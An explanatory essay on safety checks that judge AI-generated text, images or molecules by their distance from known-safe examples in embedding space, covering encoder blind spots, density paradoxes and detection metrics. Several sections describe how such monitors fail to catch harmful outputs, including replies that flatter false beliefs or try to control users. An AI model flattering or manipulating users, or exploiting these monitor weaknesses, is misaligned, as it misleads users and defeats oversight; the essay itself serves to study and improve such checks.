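# Judging the safety of novel AI-generated samples by their position in embedding space

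## How a generated sample is judged by its position

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new text, images, molecules or other data. Some of its output resembles nothing in the collection, and no one has examined it for harm. One proposed safeguard converts each output into a list of numbers, treats these as coordinates in a space, and releases only outputs that lie near examples people already consider acceptable. The main attraction of this method is that it needs no list of possible harms. However, it works only if nearness indicates harmlessness, which depends on the kind of data and how the coordinates are computed.

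*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) describes how most image generators work. They draw random noise z from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and pass it through a trained network g to get x = g(z). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens already written. A *sample* here means one output of either kind of model, such as a picture or a reply. Theorists treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the *training distribution*. Nobody can write that distribution down, so in practice, distance from it means distance from the finite set of training examples, or from some simple shape fitted to them.

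An *encoder* is a second network that turns a sample into a vector called its *embedding*, commonly with several hundred coordinates or more. Jazbec and colleagues compare images by their embeddings because two pictures can look the same to a person and still differ greatly pixel by pixel. An encoder discards much of that difference, but may also discard differences that matter for safety.

### Why generators produce unfamiliar samples

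One source of novelty is recombination. A diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step) that reached the exact optimum of its training objective would only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why real models produce new images instead. Convolutional networks work on small patches and treat a patch the same way wherever it appears in the image. These two constraints keep the network from reaching the optimum, and it assembles a mosaic of patches from different training images. With one calibrated setting, their formulas closely predicted the output of trained networks, with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image collections.

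Patch size is probably not the whole explanation. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that different networks trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces produced realistic new faces, exact copies or heavy blur. Even networks confined to local patches could produce copies or blur. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) documents another kind of generated sample, which falls between two neighbouring clusters of the data, where the real distribution has almost no probability.

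Unusual prompts can also make a model fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied a model trained to summarise BBC news. When they gave it CNN articles, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

Finally, a user may steer the generator on purpose. Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, generated 5,000 image embeddings for an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", fitted a Gaussian to them, and adjusted the generator so that its embeddings moved into the Gaussian's low-probability regions. Engineers also steer a generator when they ask for a design that meets a performance target. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) describes tests with physically unattainable targets. The generator returned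 designs for them anyway, and the tests measured whether uncertainty scores could identify those designs.

### The check in four steps

The safeguard takes a finished sample x through the following steps.

1. Encode the sample, which gives the embedding φ(x).
2. Compute a *position score* s(φ(x)), a single number for how usual the embedding is beside a stored set of reference embeddings. The distance to the closest reference embedding, with a minus sign, is a simple choice.
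3. Compare the score with a threshold γ.
4. Read a score of at least γ as "safe" and a lower one as "unsafe".

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) expresses the first three steps as one formula, in which a sample is in-distribution if s(φ(x)) ≥ γ and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. Researchers usually set γ so that 95% of new in-distribution examples pass. The formula doesn't include the fourth step, which infers whether a sample is harmful from how familiar it is. The first three steps don't justify that inference, which assumes that harmful samples lie away from the reference examples.

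In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a full system for judging text by its position in embedding space. Their reference set holds about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections. Three encoders embed each new text, and for each encoder the system computes four statistics about the text's neighbours in the reference set. A density model, fitted only to harmless examples, turns these twelve numbers into an anomaly score. They explicitly assume that harmful prompts will score as anomalous, arguing that an attack must depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for a prompt stuffed with odd symbols, but less obviously true of a politely worded request for something dangerous.

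The reference set is also distinct from the training distribution of the language model being guarded. A chat model's training text includes plenty of abuse and bad advice, so a reply can be harmful because it is close to that text. Closeness to a set of data is evidence of safety only if someone has first removed the harmful examples from it.

### Passing the known-safe and blocking the known-harmful

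Developers can use the same embedding distances to apply either of two rules. They can pass samples near known-safe examples and block the rest, or block samples near known-harmful examples and pass the rest. The two rules can agree almost entirely on familiar material, but the first blocks a sample that is far from both sets of examples, while the second passes it.

Two checks based on position can disagree about nearly every sample. Song and Elgammal pushed their image generator away from ordinary vehicles. They also collected embeddings of results they disliked, fitted a second Gaussian to them, and added a penalty for coming near it. The resulting pictures are far from both groups, so a check that passes only samples near ordinary vehicles would stop nearly all of them, while a check that stops only samples near the disliked results would stop almost none.

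Ganguly and colleagues defend the known-safe rule with an argument about effort. An attacker needs one new form of attack that the list of harms lacks, while the defender must keep extending the list. A test by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, supports the worry about lists. They trained a *guard model*, a classifier that learns from conversations labelled safe and unsafe. It does not measure distance to harmful examples, but it depends on them in the same way. It caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations resembling its training data and on average 31.3% across seven kinds of failure that Feng and colleagues had kept out of that data. (The average of 38.8% that they report also counts the familiar kind.)

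The known-safe rule can also raise false alarms on harmless material that is unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues added a distance score to the guard model and set the threshold so that the combination flagged 1% of familiar, harmless English conversations. When they tested it on harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, the combination flagged 98.4%, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance score's reference set reduced the figure to 7.6%. A developer can therefore remove most false alarms of this kind with a few examples, provided that someone has checked that the unfamiliar material is harmless.

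### Familiar, well formed, harmless

A position score measures, imperfectly, whether a sample resembles the data. Whether the sample is well formed and whether it is harmless are separate questions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may place an airplane among the cats or dogs, because it never had to learn what sets airplanes apart. Closeness in such a space does not establish that the airplane came from the same distribution.

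Whether a sample is well formed is a question of quality. Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images and discarded the 2,000 with the highest uncertainty scores, which were computed on embeddings. This filtered out poor pictures, but they did not assess hazard. Song and Elgammal were pushing for novelty, so they needed a separate test of quality, in which a second model checked every 25 steps whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a vehicle. When they switched off this test and the other restraints for the subject "alien", people's creativity ratings rose to about 4 out of 5 as the images moved away from the usual, then fell to 0 as they drifted too far.

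Being novel is also different from being harmful. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers in the neighbouring field of novelty detection generally treat a new kind of sample as something to learn from and do not assume it is malicious.

Suppose a cooking assistant whose reference set consists of ordinary English recipes. Near and far can each go with harmless and harmful:

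| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the reference recipes** | A recipe for tomato soup | A mushroom stew recipe that lists a poisonous species as edible |
| **Far from them** | The tomato soup recipe as a Swahili poem | Advice on poisoning a guest, in a home-made cipher |

The known-safe rule handles the soup and the cipher correctly, but it wrongly passes the poisonous stew, which differs from a good recipe by one word, and wrongly blocks the harmless poem. Changing the threshold moves the border between near and far, but it cannot separate a harmful sample from a harmless one at the same distance. The check's usefulness in a given application therefore depends on how many real samples are harmful but near known-safe ones, like the stew, or harmless but far from them, like the poem.

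Both cells have real examples. The Swahili conversations are in the same cell as the poem. For the stew's cell, Feng and colleagues give examples of replies that flatter a user's false beliefs or try to control what the user does. Inside one of their guard models, the internal representations of these replies lay mostly along the same line as those of familiar conversations, and adding a distance score improved detection of these replies less than it improved detection of failures that lay off the line.

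### When the item is the model's own output

Most research on out-of-distribution detection is about the inputs a classifier receives, not the samples a model generates. Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017 and describe the standard case, in which a network sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes and should refuse a picture that belongs to none of them, such as a selfie uploaded to a food classifier. Ren and colleagues noted in 2022 that the field concentrated on classification. In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues still find that many methods assume a classifier, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines the task as identifying unusual inputs.

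An unfamiliar input, such as a selfie, is a reason to distrust a classifier's prediction, but the input itself harms nobody. A generated reply reaches the user, so doubting its reliability is not enough to judge whether it is harmful. Yang and colleagues usually count a picture as out-of-distribution when its label is missing from the training labels. Free text has no such label, so the developer has to choose a reference set that determines what counts as unusual. Generated samples can also be expected to look familiar whatever their content, because generators learn to imitate, and Song and Elgammal describe them as heavily biased towards typical output.

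A prompt and its reply can differ in how unusual they are. Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of training articles and another to the embeddings of their reference summaries, then tried to distinguish CNN and Daily Mail items from BBC ones. Distance computed on the generated summaries scored 0.944, compared with 0.651 for distance computed on the articles, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In translation, however, their more refined scores did somewhat better on the inputs than on the outputs. Feng and colleagues built some of their test sets from unusual prompts and others from ordinary prompts with unusual replies. A check that uses only prompts cannot detect what is unusual in the second group.

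A language model also generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An early error can therefore spread through the rest of the text, but a monitor can intervene before the text is complete. Ganguly and colleagues ran their check every 20 tokens, which increased running time by 1.5% on a batch of 500 prompts and by 6% on a batch of 5,000.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

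Researchers compare checks by running them on samples that people have already labelled. Take 20 harmful and 100 harmless samples, with a distance for each from the known-safe examples:

| Distance | Harmful samples | Harmless samples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Below 4 | 1 | 70 |

If the check flags every sample that scores above 7, it catches 16 of the 20 harmful samples. That share, 80%, is its *recall*, which many papers call the true positive rate. It also flags 5 of the 100 harmless samples, a *false positive rate* of 5%. Catching 19 of the 20 harmful samples, or 95%, requires lowering the threshold to 4, which raises the number of harmless samples flagged to 30. The false positive rate at 95% recall is called *FPR@95*, and here it is 30%.

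*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful sample scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table contains 20 × 100 = 2,000 such pairs. The harmful sample scores as more unusual in 1,842.5 of them, counting a pair from the same row as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Even at that AUROC, the check stops 30 of every 100 harmless samples when it has to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Where harmful samples are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the samples it stops.

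FPR@95 has a second meaning in the literature. Ganguly and colleagues use it as above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of *familiar* samples pass, and reports the share of unfamiliar samples that also pass. If the harmless samples in the table count as familiar, that threshold is 7, four of the 20 harmful samples pass, and the same check has an FPR@95 of 20%.

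## What an encoder keeps and what it discards

A position score depends only on the embedding, so it can distinguish two samples only if the encoder gives them different embeddings. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then s(φ(x)) = s(φ(x′)) for every function s. If x is harmless and x′ is harmful, no threshold on any such score can pass x and block x′. Adding reference examples or changing the scoring formula does not help. A second encoder helps only if it gives the two samples different embeddings, and the same is true of the three encoders in Ganguly and colleagues' system for text.

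Exact ties are unusual, because an embedding has hundreds of coordinates, but a weaker version of the argument covers near ties. Suppose the score is the distance to the closest reference embedding, with a minus sign. By the triangle inequality,

|s(φ(x)) − s(φ(x′))| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

Two samples whose embeddings lie 0.01 apart therefore have scores at most 0.01 apart. The threshold could fall between them by chance, but the developer has no way to place it there deliberately.

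Suppose 100 outputs share a region so small that their scores are practically equal, and that 97 of them are harmless and 3 harmful. A rule based on position either passes all 100 or blocks all 100. Blocking a random half would stop half of each group on average, which is guessing. The AUROC within the region is 0.5, because all 3 × 97 = 291 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output tie. Position is still useful if people label the outputs, because the developer then learns that 3% of the outputs in this region are harmful. Blocking the whole region is better than passing it if releasing one harmful output is more than about 32 times as bad as blocking one harmless output (97 ÷ 3). However, this decision applies to the region as a whole and does not identify the three harmful outputs.

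### Mirror-image molecules

Real ties occur in chemistry. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, called *enantiomers*, which are related like a left and a right hand. Nguyen, He and Pham-Huy (2006), in *Chiral Drugs*, explain that the two forms share a chemical formula but often differ markedly in their effects on the body, because the body's proteins are built in only one of two mirror-image ways.

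Penicillamine, for example, has a D form that binds copper. Doctors prescribe it for Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. According to Pugliese, Biondi and colleagues (2021), in *D-Penicillamine*, only the D form can be used clinically, because the L form is too toxic. *Chelation in Metal Intoxication* reports that the L form causes optic neuritis, an inflammation of the optic nerve. The D form also has serious side effects. Nguyen and colleagues attribute penicillamine's toxicity "exclusively" to the L form, but Pugliese and colleagues list rash, vomiting, low platelet counts and protein in the urine among the reactions that led patients to stop taking the D form.

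The D and L forms of penicillamine are mirror images, with the same atoms, bonds and distances between atoms. An encoder that uses only this information gives both forms the same embedding. If the reference set consists of approved medicines and includes D-penicillamine, the toxic L form lies at distance zero from a known-safe example, which is the best possible score. If the developer instead blocks samples near known poisons and includes the L form among those poisons, the check also blocks the medicine.

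Xie, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *GSF-χ*, put a number on the loss. Take a property with the value y in one form and −y in its mirror image, such as the direction and amount by which the substance rotates polarised light. A model that relies on an encoder blind to reflection makes the same prediction p for both. Its mean squared error over the pair is

½[(p − y)² + (p + y)²] = p² + y²,

which is never less than y². The best it can do is predict zero for both forms, and that is wrong for each of them.

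Encoders that discard a molecule's handedness are in common use. Orsi and Reymond (2024) note in *One chiral fingerprint to find them all* that molecular fingerprints, which record the small groups of atoms in a molecule, generally leave out handedness. In *Task-adaptive multimodal molecular representations for structure-sensitive property prediction*, Lin, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested learned encoders on 31,270 mirror-image pairs, where the task was to identify which molecule had the arrangement chemists label R and which had the one they label S. The AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, with Uni-Mol, which takes three-dimensional structures as input, and 0.999 with Chemprop, which takes a diagram of atoms and bonds that marks the handedness.

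An encoder can also record a difference so faintly that distances hardly change. In *Evaluation of chirality descriptors derived from SMILES heteroencoders*, Baimacheva, Gao and Aires-de-Sousa (2025) tested encoders that read a molecule as a line of text, in which mirror-image forms differ by a single mark. One of these encoders, CDDD, normally deletes the mark before reading the line, so they switched that step off and trained a classifier on its embeddings to predict the R or S label. When the training data could include the mirror image of the molecule under test, accuracy was 39%, worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to repeat the label of the mirror image, whose embedding was almost identical. Accuracy was 77% on test molecules whose mirror images were absent from the training data. Subtracting the mirror image's embedding from each molecule's own before training raised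 the 39% to 87%.

The embeddings therefore already contained the information, but it was outweighed by what the two forms have in common. A position score can have the same problem because it compares a new sample with its closest known examples, and the closest known example to a toxic mirror image of a medicine is the medicine itself.

Developers can repair this defect once they know about it. *Q-GEM* reports that adding dihedral angles, which describe how a molecule twists around its bonds, raised the mean distance between such forms from 0.108 to 5.410. The two encoders may use different scales, so the ratio of these distances means little, but most of the original distances were close to zero.

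### Word order and negation

Two texts with different meanings can also get exactly the same embedding. The simplest text encoder gives each word a vector and averages the vectors, ignoring word order. "The red berries are poisonous, the black ones are not" and "The black berries are poisonous, the red ones are not" contain the same words, so they get the same embedding, although following the wrong one could poison someone. The average doesn't preserve which berries "not" applies to.

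Current encoders take word order into account and can give the two sentences different embeddings, but whether the difference is large enough for a position score depends on the encoder. A developer can test this by writing pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation and comparing the distance within each pair with the distance from an ordinary harmless sentence to its closest reference example. If the distance within a pair is much smaller, the check will usually treat both sentences alike.

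### Features a classifier never needed

A difference may be plain in the input and still disappear during training. Li and colleagues trained a small image network to sort pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the dogs fell almost entirely among those of the cats. They scored the pictures by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean in units of the data's own spread. The AUROC was 0.537. (Here it measures how well the score separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, not harmful from harmless.)

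A poor result like this can come from the embeddings or the score. To tell which, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, and three collections of unfamiliar pictures. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, then tested it on embeddings not used in training. A real detector cannot be trained this way, because nobody can supply examples of every unfamiliar kind in advance. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures in the harder collections.

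The oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, is better read as an estimate of how much information the encoder has lost. They treat this error as irreducible for any method that uses the encoder's embeddings, which is slightly too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, and a curved boundary might recover some of what its flat one misses.

The ordinary distance score did considerably worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from coordinates unrelated to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar samples. Suppose, for example, that an embedding has 512 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar samples, and the score is the sum of their squares. For familiar samples this sum averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If unfamiliar samples differ in only one coordinate, by four standard deviations, their sum is higher by 16 on average,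 or half a standard deviation, and the AUROC is about 0.64. A score that used only that coordinate would have an AUROC above 0.99.

Li and colleagues found the same effect in real embeddings. They ran principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together to find the directions in which the data varied most, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

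But choosing those directions required the unfamiliar pictures, and the choice did not transfer. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with unfamiliar object classes significantly worsened detection of textures and of the animals and plants in a third collection. Two more elaborate scores, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using familiar data alone. On the vision transformers, they barely improved detection or made it worse. A developer who tunes a safety check's distance measure on known harms may therefore make the check less sensitive to other harms.

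### Feature collapse and encoders that preserve distance

The dogs among the cats are an example of *feature collapse*, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) defines as an encoder mapping unfamiliar inputs into regions that familiar ones occupy. High accuracy on the original task does not rule out collapse. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks trained on a toy dataset performed equally well on test data, although one had collapsed.

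One remedy is to train the encoder f so that it roughly preserves distances, by requiring for every pair of inputs that

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0.

The left-hand inequality rules out collapse by requiring different inputs to have different embeddings. The right-hand inequality stops a tiny change in the input from causing a drastic change in the embedding, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains.

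Engineers usually try to make an encoder roughly preserve distances by using residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, so that f(x) = x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c, and c is below 1, then f multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. To limit c, they use *spectral normalisation*, which rescales each weight matrix according to its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines such an encoder with an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

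The method can work well on small problems. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) compares two models on an illustrative dataset. The model with an ordinary encoder made confident predictions even far from the training data, while the model with residual layers and spectral normalisation produced close to ideal uncertainty.

The guarantee mostly fails in full-sized networks. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most researchers let c exceed 1 because it works better in practice. With c = 1.5, the lower factor 1 − c is negative, so it rules nothing out. Image networks also shrink the image, which discards fine detail whatever the weights are. The constraint may also not cover every part of the network. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, and *On Feature Collapse* found that the batch normalisation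 layers in trained networks, which rescale the signal between convolutions, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) raises a different objection, that the less an encoder is allowed to stretch distances, the more tightly its outputs gather around their mean, which the paper counts as more collapse. This is less damaging than it sounds, because an encoder that halved every distance would leave all comparisons between distances unchanged, and the developer could halve the threshold to match.

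The choice of which distance the encoder preserves is a greater problem for safety. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that spectral normalisation ties the embedding to Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images means differences between pixels, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for such data. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a distance under which any two separate points differ in meaning, but nobody knows how to compute such a distance in general. Two images that differ only in one small but dangerous detail are close in pixel distance, so an encoder that preserved pixel distance perfectly would keep them close.

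### Pictures that people can tell apart and CLIP cannot

Many systems use a general-purpose encoder that someone else trained. CLIP, a widely used one, learned to match pictures with their captions, so it tends to keep what captions mention. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) reports a search for "CLIP-blind pairs", pictures that look different but lie close together in CLIP's space. The search used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and selected pairs that scored above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

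The researchers turned 150 such pairs into simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. The details that CLIP missed included orientation, the number of objects, the viewpoint and writing in the picture. The search deliberately looked for failures, so it shows that they occur but not how often. Some of these details, such as the dose printed on a generated medicine label, could well determine whether a picture is harmful.

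*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes a more recent collection of image pairs, in which the two pictures are much more alike but differ in a detail that changes the answer to a question about them. A human study confirmed that people reliably detect the differences, yet the CLIP similarity was 0.95. CLIP is not obviously at fault, because most of each picture is the same, and a measure of visual structure also rated the pairs as alike (0.86, where 1 means identical). The pairs are a bigger problem for the safety check than for the encoder, because a similarity computed over the whole picture gives little weight to a small part of it, even when that part is what matters.

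CLIP also struggles to tell real objects from look-alikes, according to *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (2025). The researchers subtracted the average embedding of the real objects in each category from that of the look-alikes, then averaged these differences over the other categories. Shifting embeddings along the resulting direction separated the two groups better in image searches. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain some information about the distinction, as the CDDD embeddings did about the handedness of molecules, but finding the direction required labelled examples of both groups.

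### Whether larger encoders solve the problem

There is good evidence that these are weaknesses of small or narrowly trained encoders, and that larger ones, or ones trained without labels or captions, keep more. Li and colleagues set each network's threshold to accept 95% of pictures from familiar object classes, then measured the share of pictures from unfamiliar classes that it also accepted. With a score based on the classifier's largest output, that share fell from 80% for a ResNet-50, a mid-sized network trained on ImageNet, to 45% for the largest version of DINOv2. DINOv2 also separates the CLIP-blind pairs, but the researchers who collected those pairs chose them for that property and did not search for pairs that CLIP separates and DINOv2 does not.

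The improvement is slow, however. On the same unfamiliar object classes, the oracle's error was still above 5% with the largest DINOv2, and the best of six practical scores did much worse than the oracle. Part of the improvement may also come from earlier training on the "unfamiliar" material. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that detection was much better in those whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the unfamiliar classes came. An encoder can't have that advantage with a sample unlike anything in its training data.

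Scaling up has improved CLIP less. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tests whether a model can match both pictures in a pair to the right captions, with 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of visual detail. The original CLIP succeeded on 19% of pairs. The best of the later models, with just under 1 billion parameters, reached 39%, and one with 5 billion reached 33%. Larger models and more data helped with only two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. Changing the training may help more. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that retraining several CLIP models to capture visual detail improved their average scores on this test.

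With molecules, scale does not help if the input lacks the relevant information. *qcGEM* attributes Uni-Mol's inability to distinguish mirror-image molecules to the geometric features it uses, which are the same for both forms, and notes that pre-training on a very large number of structures did not help.

An encoder can also keep too much. Every new sample differs from the stored ones in some respect, and an encoder that recorded every difference would place harmless new samples far from the reference set along with harmful ones. Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs a coarse representation, one that keeps the attributes separating the groups of interest and ideally nothing else. For a safety check, those are the attributes that make a sample harmful. Choosing them requires some knowledge of the possible harms, but judging samples by position was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

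## Why high density does not mean a sample belongs

Even if an encoder keeps the differences that matter, the developer still needs a score for how usual an embedding is. An obvious candidate is density, the probability per unit of volume at a point. A generative model fitted to the reference data assigns a density to each new sample, and the check passes the sample if that density is high enough. Christopher Bishop proposed using density this way in 1994 to decide when not to trust a neural network's prediction. In 2018, two groups of researchers found that the rule could fail even on pictures that people can easily tell apart.

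### How a model assigns a density

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the reply has a probability of 0.01. PixelCNN, an image generator, works the same way with pixels.

Many other image generators treat pixel values as continuous. Any exact picture then has probability zero, so these models assign a density instead, which gives a probability only when multiplied by a volume. A *normalising flow* is a reversible network f that turns a picture x into a vector z of the same size. To generate a picture, the flow draws z from a standard Gaussian and runs in reverse. The density of an existing picture follows from

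log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the Gaussian log density of the vector, and the second corrects for how much f expands or shrinks volume around x. Diffusion models and variational autoencoders (which compress a picture into a short code and reconstruct it) give a lower bound on the log density. With more computation, a diffusion model can also closely approximate the density.

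Training raises the average log density of the training examples, but it does not directly control the density of unfamiliar pictures, because nothing in the training objective refers to them. The total probability is always 1, so density that rises in one place must fall somewhere else, though not necessarily on unfamiliar pictures.

### Higher density for unfamiliar pictures

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained the normalising flow Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used it to compute the density of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They repeated the test with a model trained on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and compared new pictures from that set with handwritten digits from MNIST. They reported the results in bits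 per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The unfamiliar pictures had the higher density in both tests. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. A picture of a house number therefore typically had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a photograph like those the model was trained on.

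PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also gave unfamiliar pictures a higher density than familiar ones, as did Glow when it was trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Neither stopping the training early nor averaging the likelihoods of five models helped. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

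Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same effect. When they used Glow's density to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the AUROC was 0.075, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would improve the result for this pair but ruin others, because the unreversed density separated CIFAR-10 perfectly from random noise and had an AUROC of 0.938 against small ImageNet pictures. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar sample will turn up can't know whether to reverse the score.

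Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.063 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a normalising flow and 0.064 with a diffusion model.

There is a further puzzle. Although the CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a high density, it never generates pictures that look like them.

### Density, volume and probability

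A model can assign a region high density and still almost never draw a sample from it, because a region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume. For example, in a standard 512-dimensional Gaussian, each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the natural log of the density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. The squared distance of a random draw averages 512, so draws lie near r = √512 ≈ 22.6, with about 95% between 21.2 and 24.0. The log density is 512/2 = 256 higher at the centre than at a typical draw, so the centre is about 10^111 times as dense.

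But draws near the centre practically never occur. A ball of radius 11.3 has half the radius of one that reaches the typical draws, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 2^512, or about 10^154. The higher density inside the smaller ball offsets this by a factor of at most 10^111, so the chance of a draw landing there is less than 1 in 10^43.

The *typical set* of a distribution consists of the points whose log density is close to the average. In the Gaussian example, it is a thin shell at radius 22.6. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that something similar happens with pictures. They illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but the pictures drawn from this Gaussian never resemble it.

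Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) suggest why house numbers in particular have high density. The house-number images (SVHN) have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. Using a quadratic approximation, they showed that this lower variance raises SVHN's density relative to CIFAR-10's in a simplified version of Glow, whatever weights the network has learned. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that moving either collection's pixel values towards grey would raise its density.

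*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) makes the argument in one dimension. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the model has learned it perfectly. If unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, their average log density under the model is −0.92, which is higher than the training data's −1.42. The gap is about 0.495 nats, and it grows to 253 nats across 512 independent coordinates.

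But the typical set is probably not the whole explanation. If Glow had fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, it would have mapped CIFAR-10 pictures to vectors about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre. Choi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces were all closer to the centre than that, at average distances between 42 and 54. Scoring pictures by how far they were from the expected distance gave an AUROC of 0.744 for SVHN but only 0.229 for the faces.

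They had more success when they trained five models and scored each picture by the mean of its five log densities minus their variance. On Gaussian data this score is highest at the centre, as density is, so it cannot recognise the typical set. It still reached an AUROC of 1.00 for SVHN and 0.997 for the faces, because the five log densities varied more for unfamiliar pictures. Five perfect models would give identical densities, so this suggests that errors in the fitted models partly explain why unfamiliar pictures can receive high density.

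### Entropy and thin regions

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the paradox by splitting the average log density into two parts. If the new samples follow a distribution Q and the model's distribution is P, then

average log density = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q and P are identical and grows as they differ. The entropy H(Q) measures how spread out Q is and does not depend on the model. Simple data have low entropy, which can raise their average log density by more than the KL divergence lowers it.

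This happens in the one-dimensional example. The narrower distribution has a divergence of 1.81 nats, while the training distribution has none. But the narrower distribution's entropy is 2.30 nats lower, so its average log density is 0.49 nats higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show that a large gap between the averages can carry over to individual samples. With 512 coordinates, their inequality guarantees that a random unfamiliar sample has a higher density than a random familiar one at least 99.6% of the time.

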